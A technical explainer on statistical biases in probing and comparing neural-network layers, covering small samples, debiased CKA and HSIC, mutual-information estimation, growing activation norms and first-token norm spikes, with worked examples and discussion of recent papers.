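With 100 samples, the random choice of test items would account for only about ±7 points of error. The rest of the error comes from training on a small sample and, in brain scans, from correlated observations. The spread of scores across folds understates the error because the folds share most of their training data. Even in the best case, intervals based on that spread were only 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

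AUROC is also unstable in small samples. *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions*, which used data from digital mental health programmes, found that the AUROC of single folds had a standard deviation of 0.20 with 100 people, 0.10 with 400, and 0.03 with 3,654.

Varoquaux also showed that choosing among many analyses of a small sample can produce a misleadingly high score. He scrambled the labels of a brain-scan dataset so that the true accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. Their scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 scanning sessions, but the highest was 71% with only four sessions. Choosing among layers in a sweep is much like choosing among these variants.

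Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, calculated the accuracy needed to make luck an unlikely explanation. For two equally common classes and a p-value below 0.05, their thresholds are 70% with 20 items, 58% with 100, 56% with 200 and 53.6% with 500. They call these minimum accuracies, but a score has to exceed the value their formula gives. With 20 items, a guessing probe gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time, so 70% isn't enough and the probe needs 15 correct.

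They also concluded that small samples push accuracy above chance. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* disputed this after finding that nested cross-validation and simple train–test splits averaged 50% accuracy on pure noise at every sample size. Only methods that pooled training and test data gave inflated averages. The thresholds are still needed, because accuracy on a single small test can be well above 50% even when the average is unbiased.

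Scores can also fall well below chance in cross-validation with few samples and weak signals, as Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues showed. In an extreme case, a classifier ignores the activations and always predicts the more common training label. If each class has ten items, leaving one item out makes the other class more common in the training set, so the classifier gets every item wrong. A score of 40% in a small cross-validation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer has learned the property backwards.

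### Scoring the whole learning curve

Instead of choosing one training size, a researcher can score how quickly the probe learns. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did this by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations predict the labels well, the message can be short. Their online code works like this:

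1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. A label that the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat with larger blocks until all the labels are sent, and add up the bits.

Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. The total code length is close to the area under a curve of loss against the number of training examples, so a layer gets a shorter code if its probe learns from few examples. Here is an invented example with 800 yes/no labels and two layers, C and D.

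| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Bits, layer C | Bits, layer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 85 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 150 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 288 | 240 |
| All 800 | | 623 | 595 |

This method can distinguish layers whose final accuracies are almost equal. In ELMo, Voita and Titov's probes for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.5% at layer 1 and 97.3% at layer 2, and which layer scored higher depended on the random seed. The codes were 96,000 bits long for layer 1 and 115,000 for layer 2, and layer 1 had the shorter code with all five seeds. But the seeds changed only the training of the probe, so this doesn't show that the result would hold for new text.

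They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights plus those needed for the labels. They report that the two codes agree, but the codes differ on which layer is better for two of the seven tasks. For naming types of entity, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 (27,000 bits against 30,000), while the online code was slightly shorter at layer 2 (26,000 against 27,000). The codes also differed in this way for relations between words. The differences were small, so neither code establishes which layer is better for those two tasks.

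Description length still depends on dataset size. In the invented example, layer C has the shorter code after 400 labels (335 bits against 355 for layer D), but layer D has the shorter code after 800. Whitney and colleagues found the same in ELMo, where layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples and layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838.

The codelength also depends on the penalty, especially in the early blocks, where the probe has far more weights than examples. An unpenalised probe there can give the correct label a probability of 0.001, which adds about ten bits to the codelength, whereas guessing between two labels adds one. Each group of related examples, such as the tokens from one text, must also stay within a single block. Otherwise, training on some of a text's tokens will help the probe predict the rest in the next block. The method remains in use, for instance in *Evaluation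 Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss instead of the dataset and counting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. On ELMo, a probe needed 237,967 examples to reach a loss of 0.1 at layer 1 and 474,838 at layer 2, and it never reached that loss at layer 0. With only 461 examples, the method correctly shows that no layer has reached the target yet. A second measure adds up the loss above the target as the number of examples grows.

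The ranking of the layers can still depend on the target accuracy. In the earlier example, the class-average probe reaches an accuracy of 0.75 with about 80 examples at layer A and about 330 at layer B. Layer B reaches 0.80 with about 970 examples, and layer A never does. But the researcher now has to state the target, which makes the claim more precise than "layer A is better".

### The same number of components at every layer

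Another response is to reduce every layer to the same number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and the researcher keeps, say, the first 50. By Cover's formula, a probe on 50 components can fit half of all labellings of 102 points, but practically none of the labellings of 500 points. Perfect training accuracy on 500 items would then be evidence that the activations are related to the labels, and the error peak would move to about 50 examples.

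Whether this makes layers more comparable depends on how much of the signal the 50 components keep. PCA doesn't use the labels, so a property can lie within the first 50 components at one layer and mostly outside them at another. Suppose the components keep the whole distance between the classes at layer A. If they also keep it at layer B, layer B's accuracy with 200 examples rises from 0.72 to 0.81, correctly putting it ahead of layer A. If they keep only half of the squared distance at layer B, its accuracy stays at 0.72 with 200 examples and can't exceed 0.76 however many examples are used. The learning curves then no longer cross, but only because PCA has removed the signal that made layer B better.

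Using 50 components at every layer is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't reliably correct the comparison between layers. A researcher can repeat the sweep with 20, 50 and 200 components, fitting the PCA on the training set each time. If the same layers score highest each time, the number of dimensions probably isn't causing the peak. If the order changes, it is safer to tune the number of components at each layer, as with the penalty, and compare the layers' learning curves.

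## How do sample size and dimension bias dependence scores?

A shortage of examples distorts dependence scores too, even though computing them doesn't require fitting weights or choosing a penalty. It usually raises the scores, and by more at some layers than at others.

### Two tables of similarities

HSIC compares two n × n matrices of similarities between n examples, called kernel matrices. K_ij is the similarity between the activations of examples i and j, and L_ij is the similarity between their labels. A linear kernel uses the dot product as the similarity, so if labels are coded as +1 and −1, L_ij is +1 when the two examples share a label and −1 when they don't.

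The researcher first centres both matrices. For a linear kernel, this amounts to subtracting the average activation vector and the average label. Then

HSIC(K, L) = Σ K_ij L_ij / (n − 1)², summed over all i and j.

CKA rescales this using the same quantity for each matrix paired with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

Doubling every activation quadruples linear HSIC but leaves linear CKA unchanged. If the activation and the label are both single numbers, linear CKA is the square of their correlation.

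### Why unrelated data score above zero

For equally common labels, linear HSIC is about a quarter of the squared distance between the two class averages. Even when the labels are unrelated to the activations, the averages differ by chance, and every direction adds to the squared distance, as it did for the class-average probe. With n examples and p independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average HSIC is then about p/n. For 200 examples, that is 0.25 with 50 directions and about 20 with 4,096, although the true value is zero in both cases.

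*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to the diagonals of the two matrices, where i and j are the same example. The sum includes these n diagonal terms. Every example is very similar to itself in both matrices, so these terms count as agreement even when the activations and labels are unrelated.

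CKA removes the overall scale, but a positive floor remains. Take Gaussian activations that vary equally in p directions, and a fixed label vector, centred and rescaled to length 1. Centring uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves m = n − 1. We can then estimate the average CKA in three steps:

1. The numerator is the squared length of the activations' projection onto the label vector. Each of the p directions contributes 1 on average, so the total is p.
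2. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. In coordinates that leave out the centred direction, K has m diagonal entries, whose squares average p(p + 2), and m(m − 1) others, whose squares average p. The sum is mp(p + m + 1).
3. Dividing p by √(mp(p + m + 1)) gives

floor ≈ √p / √(m(p + m + 1)).

If the activations vary more in some directions than in others, the same formula holds with p as the effective dimension (the participation ratio). For two unrelated sets of activations with the same effective dimension, the CKA floor is about p/(p + n).

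| Examples | Effective dimension | Floor against a yes/no label | Floor against unrelated activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.058 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 0.069 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 4,096 | 0.018 | 0.67 |

With 200 examples, the score against a label can therefore double from one layer to another even if neither layer depends on the label. Real activations don't vary equally in all 4,096 directions, but even the effective dimensions of layers A and B in the previous section, 20 and 400, give floors of 0.021 and 0.058.

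Bias, rather than noise, causes this false peak. In repeated experiments, the score at an effective dimension of 50 would vary around 0.032 with a standard deviation of about 0.006, and the score at 4,096 would vary even less. More examples lower the floor at both dimensions but increase the ratio between the two floors, from about two with 200 examples to about five with 2,000.

Labels with more classes raise the floor further. If a researcher codes K equally common classes with one column per class, the floor is √(K − 1) times as high as it is for two classes. For ten classes and 200 examples, it rises from about 0.10 at an effective dimension of 50 to 0.21 at 4,096.

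### Brain scans with the images shuffled

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that bias alone can make unrelated data look similar. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns, from about 0.07 to 0.71 according to the approximation they quote. The score for unrelated matrices approaches 1 only if both have far more columns than rows.

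They then compared the layers of two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The recordings were brain scans (fMRI) for 720 pictures and magnetic measurements (MEG) for 1,854. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses to break the match with the pictures, and also replaced the responses with random numbers.

Ordinary CKA increased over the layers of both networks for both the real and the shuffled responses. The real responses scored slightly higher than the shuffled ones for fMRI and the same for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have reported that deeper layers resemble the brain more closely, even though most or all of the increase was unrelated to which picture the person saw.

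Brain regions also differ in size. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and the left fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, had 112. By the formula, random data with 997 measurement points would score about twice as high against any given layer as random data with 112.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain data, because shuffled brain data and random numbers scored differently. Effective dimension is a simpler explanation. Shuffling keeps the correlations between measurement points, while independent random numbers have none, so they have a higher effective dimension and therefore a higher floor. The researchers also tried matching the mean and standard deviation at each point, but this doesn't add those correlations, and it didn't change the scores.

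### Removing the self-comparisons

The remedy is to leave out the self-comparisons and adjust the centring to match. Set the diagonals of both uncentred matrices to zero. Let k_i and l_i be the sums of row i in each matrix, and let S_K and S_L be the sums of all their entries. The unbiased estimate is

HSIC_u = [Σ K_ij L_ij + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) × Σ k_i l_i] / (n(n − 3)).

The unbiased HSIC estimator needs at least four examples, and it averages to the true HSIC. Using it for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. Debiased CKA isn't exactly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates can still be biased, but the remaining bias is usually small.

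Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data, and slightly positive for real fMRI responses but not for MEG. Only the debiased scores recovered the pattern from earlier work, in which early visual regions match the lower layers of a network and later regions match the upper ones. Because the scans came from three people and the scores were small, the agreement with earlier work is more informative than the exact scores.

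If the true value is zero, chance should put many debiased estimates below zero, so a negative score doesn't mean that similar activations go with different labels. Replacing negative estimates with zero would make the average positive again. For Gaussian activations unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of debiased CKA with n examples is about √2/n at any effective dimension, or 0.007 with 200 examples. The highest score among 32 such layers would average about 0.015 if their errors were independent, so the researcher still has to correct for selecting the highest layer.

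The bias distorts comparisons between layers, but it does not invalidate a permutation test at a single layer. Shuffling the labels changes neither matrix's spread, so the shuffled scores have the same floor as the real score. A max-statistic test over all layers needs debiased or standardised scores because the floor differs between layers.

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each of 1,024 captions, and averaged its activations over the 128 tokens it generated. The debiased CKA between these averages and an image model's representations of the matching pictures was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token position and 0.18 for an average over the prompt.

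Averaging reduces noise, so they tested whether less noise alone could raise the score. They added random noise to the averaged activations, once with the correct pictures and once with the pictures shuffled. The noise lowered debiased CKA when the pictures were correct and made no difference when they were shuffled. It raised ordinary CKA, as expected, because noise in every direction increases the effective dimension and so raises the floor. They also attribute a rise in ordinary CKA to shuffling, but shuffling alone can't change either floor, so that rise probably comes from the noise in the shuffled test.

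The same study plots debiased CKA by layer. The middle layers did best for prompt tokens, but late layers did well for generated tokens. The floor can't explain that contrast, which is further evidence that the best depth depends on which tokens the researcher uses.

### What an unbiased score leaves out

Even the true CKA doesn't measure how well a probe can predict a property. In the previous section, a probe with unlimited data reached 0.79 accuracy at layer A and 0.84 at layer B. The true linear CKA with the label is 0.14 at layer A and 0.05 at layer B, so CKA ranks the layers in the opposite order however many examples there are.

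This happens because CKA divides by the activations' variation in all directions. Layer B separates the classes better, but it also varies in 400 directions, almost all of them unrelated to the label. A probe can learn to ignore those directions, but they lower the layer's CKA score. CKA can therefore peak at a layer because it has little unrelated variation, even if the property is easier to read from another layer.

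### Recording only some of the features

Chun and colleagues found that debiased CKA can also be too low. In neuroscience, electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Debiased CKA corrects for the limited number of examples but not for the missing neurons. Its denominator comes from comparing a set of neurons with itself, which includes comparing each neuron with itself. These self-comparisons make the denominator too large and the score too low.

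Let γ be the effective dimension of the whole population and Q the number of neurons recorded. If every neuron has the same variance, then debiased CKA is on average about

true CKA / √((1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a) × (1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)),

where a and b are the two populations. In one of their simulated cases, two populations with 300 dimensions are perfectly aligned, so the true CKA is 1. With 200 neurons from each, the formula gives 0.40.

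This error does not arise if the researcher uses all 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream and wants to describe only those. It does arise if they keep a random 200 coordinates to save computing time. When the layer is compared with a single label column, only the layer's side needs correcting, so the score falls by about 4% at a layer with an effective dimension of 20 and by 42% at one with 400. Sampling coordinates therefore puts the false peak at the layer with the lower effective dimension, whereas having few examples favours the layer with the higher one.

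Chun and colleagues correct this by also leaving out each neuron's comparison with itself. Their estimator needs the activations, not just the kernel matrices. In simulations with a true value of 1, the estimator stayed close to 1 where debiased CKA fell far below.

### Counting bits

Mutual information is harder to estimate than HSIC. For two variables that each take a limited number of values, it is

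I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

summed over all pairs of values. It is zero if the variables are independent. The plug-in estimate replaces each probability with the share of examples that have that value or pair of values.

Activations are continuous, so the researcher has to sort them into bins. Splitting each of 4,096 coordinates into just two bins gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, so practically every example lands in its own cell, and knowing the cell determines the label. For a balanced yes/no label, the plug-in estimate of mutual information is therefore 1 bit, the maximum, at every layer, even if the researcher shuffles the labels.

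Coarser bins reduce this bias but don't remove it. If two unrelated variables take A and B values, the plug-in estimate of their mutual information averages about (A − 1)(B − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. With 200 examples and a yes/no label, that average is about 0.01 bits if the activations fall into four groups and 0.05 if they fall into 16. A layer whose activations spread over more groups therefore gets a higher score on average, even if its activations are equally unrelated to the label.

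Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, reduced the number of values by using a second neural network to compress activations from one or more layers and tokens into a single code from a fixed list. They computed the plug-in estimate from counts of how often pairs of codes occurred together, and used it to study how far ahead a language model plans. They found that next-token predictions draw most on the last layers and the most recent tokens.

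They interpret only relative values, dividing each estimate by the largest in the same experiment, partly because the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes. They also analyse the estimate's finite-sample error and a bias-corrected version. The correction matters because dividing by the largest value doesn't remove a floor that varies from one comparison to the next.

Compression can also make the estimate too low, since the estimate misses any information that the codes discard. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues chose mutual information partly because a probe's score reflects the probe as well as the network. But the compressing network is also a trained model, and its errors, like a probe's, can differ between layers.

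Another approach estimates a lower bound on mutual information without bins. A common version trains a network to pick the match for a given activation vector from n candidates. The estimate is log₂ n plus the average log₂ of the probability that the network gives the correct match. A probability can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ n, which is 7.6 bits for 200 candidates. If two layers share 10 and 20 bits with another set of activations, both can score 7.6. The ceiling doesn't matter for a yes/no label, because the true value is at most 1 bit.

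Other lower bounds have a similar limit. If a variable takes 40,000 equally likely values, 200 draws will more often than not contain no repeats, just like draws from a variable with infinitely many values. A method that has to be valid for every distribution can't distinguish the two, so it can't reliably certify much more than log₂ 40,000, or about 15 bits.

The true mutual information between the label and the full set of token vectors can only stay level or fall with depth, because each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, and this processing can't add information about the label. If an estimate for the full set rises to a peak in the middle of the network, the rise must come from the estimation method. For a single token's vector, the true mutual information can rise, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

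### When HSIC stands in for mutual information

Mutual information is hard to estimate, so some researchers compute HSIC and treat the result as mutual information. They usually use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/(2σ²)). With this kernel, the true HSIC, like mutual information, is zero only if the variables are independent. Beyond that, there is no fixed conversion between the two. HSIC isn't in bits, and its value depends on the bandwidth σ and the magnitude of the activations.

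In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary, biased HSIC in this way to study language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. At each generated token, they compared the last layer's activations with that layer's activations for the correct answer. Most tokens had low scores, with occasional sharp peaks, often at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The researchers concluded that the model's state is especially informative about the answer at these peaks.

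These peaks are over tokens at a single layer, so they offer no support for claims about depth. The evidence that they reflect information is also weak, for several reasons:

- HSIC needs n paired examples. Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem, where one vector for the token faces one vector for the answer, and they don't explain what the n pairs are.
- Gaussian similarities lie between 0 and 1, so their formula can't give more than 1. They report averages of up to 4.04 for one model and as low as 0.04 for another, so the published values must involve some other scaling.
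- They count a token as a peak if its score exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. With normally distributed noise, 0.35% of tokens would pass. In one of their six reasoning models 0.51% passed, which is hardly more, though the others had between 1.1% and 4.8%.
- They prove that more mutual information limits the model's error rate. But the proof concerns the information that each token adds to all the earlier ones, and a peak at one token could repeat what the model had already worked out.

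Their strongest evidence doesn't depend on HSIC. When they prevented the models from writing the words found at the peaks, accuracy on mathematics problems fell considerably, while blocking the same number of other words had little effect. This shows that the words matter for the models' reasoning, but not that the activations at those words contain more information about the answer. A simple check would be to pair each problem with the answer to a different one. If "Wait" still gave a peak, that peak would have nothing to do with the correct answer.

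Wang and colleagues found a similar peak using debiased CKA, which is better protected against this bias. When they inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the model's description of a scene, the debiased CKA between the activations and the picture rose sharply at that phrase. In their main experiment, shuffling the pictures lowered the scores to the level of unrelated data. These results are better evidence that a general phrase can accompany a real change in the activations, though they compare activations with pictures rather than correct answers.

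In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) used HSIC to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. They expected the activations for a hallucinated answer to depend less on the activations for the question. Their method, HIDE, selects up to 20 important tokens from the input and the same number from the output, and treats a low HSIC between the two sets as a sign of hallucination.

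They give the unbiased formula but don't use it, because it needs at least four tokens and many answers are shorter. Their replacement keeps the zero diagonals but changes (n − 1), (n − 2) and (n − 3) to n. This makes the score depend on the number of tokens. Suppose every pair of input tokens has similarity a and every pair of output tokens has similarity b, so that there is no pattern for the two sets to share. The unbiased estimate is then exactly zero, while HIDE's score is

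ab(n − 1)/n².

That is 0.25ab for two tokens and 0.05ab for 20. HIDE would therefore tend to flag long answers more often than short ones of two or more tokens, even if the dependence were the same. HSIC also requires row i of both matrices to describe the same example, but HIDE selects the input and output tokens separately, so the fifth token in one list has no natural connection to the fifth in the other.

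HIDE can still be a useful detector. For two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, its AUROCs averaged 0.69 and 0.71 over four sets of questions, well above those of other methods that need only one answer per question. But these results don't establish that hallucinated answers are less dependent on the input. A comparison with a detector that uses only the number of tokens would show how much of the performance comes from length.

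Chatterjee and colleagues took the activations from a middle layer, citing Skean and colleagues, and reported that the choice of layer hardly affected performance. A dependence that weakens during hallucination could explain this if the weakening occurred throughout the network. A score that mostly reflects the number of tokens could also explain it, since that number is the same at every layer.

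## How do growing activation norms change the scores?

In many transformers, the norm (length) of the activation vectors grows from layer to layer. The norm is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared coordinates. If a late layer's vectors were an early layer's vectors multiplied by ten, both layers would hold the same information about any label, but some probe and dependence scores would differ greatly between them.

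### Why the vectors get longer

Most current language models normalise before each block (pre-norm). A block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, but the model adds the block's output to the original. If h is a token's vector and u is the update, then

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖².

The last term is never negative, so the norm grows unless the update points far enough backwards for 2 h·u to cancel that term. Suppose a vector starts with length 10 and each of 32 layers adds an update of length 10. The final length is about 57 if every update is at right angles to the current vector, and 330 if every update points in the same direction as the vector. To keep the length at 10, every update would have to point at 120 degrees to the current vector. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), updates tend to point along the stream because each layer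 computes its update from the stream.

Some older models, such as BERT, normalise after each addition instead. This resets the length every time, so their norms stay bounded.

### How much do they grow?

In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, or nearly fivefold in total. Some of the model's weights also grew exponentially with depth. They favour the explanation that a block can't easily erase old information, because it reads a normalised copy that no longer shows how large a vector to subtract. It can more easily outweigh the old information by writing something slightly larger. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the norm fell at some layers.

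*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that activation norms grow by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, compared with 4.3 in the older GPT-2 small. These factors are only a rough guide, because the paper's figures for growth per layer would give rather different totals over the full depth.

Design choices strongly affect how large activation norms become. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) changed how the normalisation steps depend on depth. In one of their comparisons between models with 1.3 billion parameters, the change raised the variance of the final residual stream 94-fold, making the norm roughly ten times larger. The model with the larger norm also predicted text better, so a large norm is not in itself a defect.

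*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports average norms of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31 for Llama-3.2-1B. That model has only 16 layers, so the numbers may belong to another model and need checking before anyone reuses them. The paper also attributes exponential growth to updates that point along the stream, but its growth formula leaves out the h·u term and so describes updates at right angles to the stream.

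### A fixed penalty gets weaker

A probe with an L2 penalty, the usual penalty on large weights, chooses its weights w and constant b to minimise

average loss(w·x + b, y) + λ‖w‖²,

where x is an activation vector, y its label and λ the strength of the penalty. Now multiply every activation by c, and write v = cw. Because w·(cx) = v·x, the probe now minimises

average loss(v·x + b, y) + (λ/c²)‖v‖².

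This is the original problem with the penalty divided by c². A norm 10 times larger therefore makes the penalty 100 times weaker, and a norm 4.4 times larger makes it about 19 times weaker.

Suppose the activations at every layer of a network are the same except for their length. As in layer B from the earlier examples, they vary equally in 400 directions, and the classes are a distance of 2 apart. A researcher trains a least-squares probe with λ = 1 on 400 examples at each layer. At the first layer, the standard deviation in each direction is 1.

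| Norm relative to the first layer | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Accuracy, λ tuned at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 4.4 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

With the fixed penalty, accuracy falls by 12 points although the information never changes. This is close to the worst case, because the researcher has as many training examples as directions.

The bias can also favour the middle of the network. If the signal lies in directions where the activations vary little, the same λ can be too large for the short vectors of early layers and too small for the long vectors of late ones, so that the scores peak in between.

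Standardising each coordinate, as in the routine described at the start, gives every layer the same overall scale and removes this problem. Tuning λ at each layer also works, but the range of penalties searched has to be wide enough, because if the norm grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the best λ grows a hundredfold.

### Fixed training settings do the same

If a probe has no explicit penalty, a limit on the number of training steps acts as a hidden penalty, as it did for logistic regression on separable data. Under gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, activations that are c times as large make the gradient c times as large. A given change in the weights also has c times the effect on the probe's output, so the output changes c² times as fast.

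At a layer with ten times the norm, the same number of steps therefore amounts to a hundred times as much training, so the hidden penalty is about a hundred times weaker. If the steps are too large, the weights overshoot and may never settle. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, takes steps of roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size, so the speed-up is closer to c than to c².

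A learning rate that suits the middle layers can leave probes on early layers undertrained and probes on late layers unstable, which lowers the scores at both ends of the curve. Plotting the training loss at the first, middle and last layers would reveal either problem.

### A kernel with a fixed bandwidth

Dependence scores with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), are even more sensitive to scale. Two activations of norm r at right angles to each other are √2 × r apart, so their similarity is exp(−r²/σ²). With the bandwidth σ fixed at 100, this similarity falls from 0.99 at norm 10 to 0.37 at norm 100 and practically zero at norm 1,000, so all examples look almost identical at norm 10 and unrelated to each other at norm 1,000.

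Suppose there are 200 examples, half labeled yes and half labeled no. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the activations of two different examples (their dot product divided by the product of their norms) is 0.1 if they share a label and 0 if they don't. Only the activation norm changes with depth.

| Norm | Unbiased HSIC, σ = 100 | Ordinary CKA, σ = 100 | Ordinary linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
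| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

HSIC is about 40 times as high at norm 100 as at norm 10, then falls to nearly zero at larger norms. If the norm grew from 10 to 1,000 by the same factor at each layer, HSIC would peak halfway through the network. A bandwidth of 30 would move the peak to about a quarter of the depth. Even fivefold growth can produce a peak if the norm passes the bandwidth along the way. As the norm grows from 60 to 300, HSIC rises from 0.013 to 0.020 at norm 100, then falls below 0.001.

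Rescaling HSIC to CKA fixes only part of this problem. At small norms, the numerator and denominator shrink together, so CKA stays close to its linear value. At large norms, each example is similar only to itself, and ordinary CKA falls to 0.07 for any balanced yes/no label, whether or not the label is related to the activations. Growing norms therefore produce a false decline in CKA instead of the false peak in HSIC.

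A better remedy is to set σ separately at each layer to the median distance between pairs of activations. When the activations grow by a factor of c, so does the median distance, and the kernel matrix stays the same. In this example, unbiased HSIC would be 0.016 at every norm. A single median for the whole network would not work, because it is another fixed bandwidth. Setting σ per layer removes only the effect of scale, so the biases from few examples and many dimensions still have to be corrected separately.

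### Which scores ignore the scale?

The table shows what happens when a researcher multiplies every activation at a layer by 10 and changes nothing else.

| Score | Effect |
|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty, fully fitted | None |
| Probe that picks the nearer class average | None |
| Probe with a fixed L2 penalty | Penalty 100 times weaker |
| Gradient descent with fixed rate and steps | Like 100 times as much training |
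| Linear HSIC against a label | 100 times as high |
| Linear CKA | None |
| Gaussian HSIC or CKA, fixed bandwidth | Can change greatly |
| Gaussian HSIC or CKA, median bandwidth | None |
| True mutual information | None |
| Mutual information from bins of fixed width | Usually higher, since activations fill more bins |

To test whether the whole pipeline is sensitive to norms, a researcher can multiply one layer's saved activations by a constant and recompute that layer's score. If the score changes, the differences between layers partly reflect their norms.

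### Three kinds of rescaling

Papers use the word "normalised" for at least three different operations. Take two tokens with activations (3, 4) and (6, 8).

Global scaling divides every activation at a layer by one number, such as the layer's average norm. This removes differences in overall scale between layers and changes nothing else, so if one token's vector is twice as long as another's at the same layer, it stays twice as long.

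Per-feature standardisation, which is usual in probing, rescales each coordinate separately, so a coordinate that varied very little now counts as much as one that varied a lot. An unpenalised linear probe can undo this with its weights, but linear CKA and penalised probes cannot, so their scores can change.

Per-token normalisation divides each token's vector by its own norm. Both tokens become (0.6, 0.8), so if a label depends only on the norm, no probe can read it afterwards. Layer normalisation in a transformer is a version of this. It subtracts the average of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and, in some models, adds a learned shift. A linear probe can absorb every step into its weights and bias except the division, because the divisor differs from token to token.

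If all tokens at a layer had the same norm, per-token normalisation would only scale the whole layer by a constant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and found them tightly concentrated. This doesn't contradict the growth measurements, because norms can be similar across the tokens of one layer and still grow from layer to layer.

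### The first token

The first token often has an unusually large norm. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured its relative norm in 16 language models. The highest value was about 310, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. In a randomly initialised Gemma-3-4B, the relative norm was 1.00, so these spikes result from training.

A token with a very large norm can distort scores when a researcher averages over tokens. Llama's software puts a special marker before every text, and the marker's vector is always the same because no token comes before it. If its norm is 310 times that of the other vectors, it adds a component with 6.2 times the norm of an ordinary token's vector to the average of a 50-token text, but only 1.6 times that norm to the average of a 200-token text. The average therefore strongly encodes text length. If positive reviews tend to be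 longer than negative ones, a probe could appear to detect sentiment at the layers where the marker's norm is large.

Gahtan and colleagues also tested how token norms affect CKA. They averaged the activations over each of 10,000 passages, computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers, and combined the results into an "effective depth". The effective depth is 1 if all layers are alike and equals the number of layers if none are related. They then divided each token's vector by its norm and repeated the calculation. The last column below comes from their published percentages.

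| Model | Largest first-token ratio | Effective depth, raw | Effective depth, normalised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 2.29 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.9 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

A 48-layer network such as Gemma-3-12B would have an effective depth of 1.96 if every layer added an equally large update unrelated to the others. Gemma's raw score is above that value and its normalised score is below it, so normalising the tokens reverses the conclusion about whether Gemma's layers are more or less alike than those of such a network. Normalising can change the score because it rescales tokens by different factors, and linear CKA ignores rescaling only when the factor is the same for every token.

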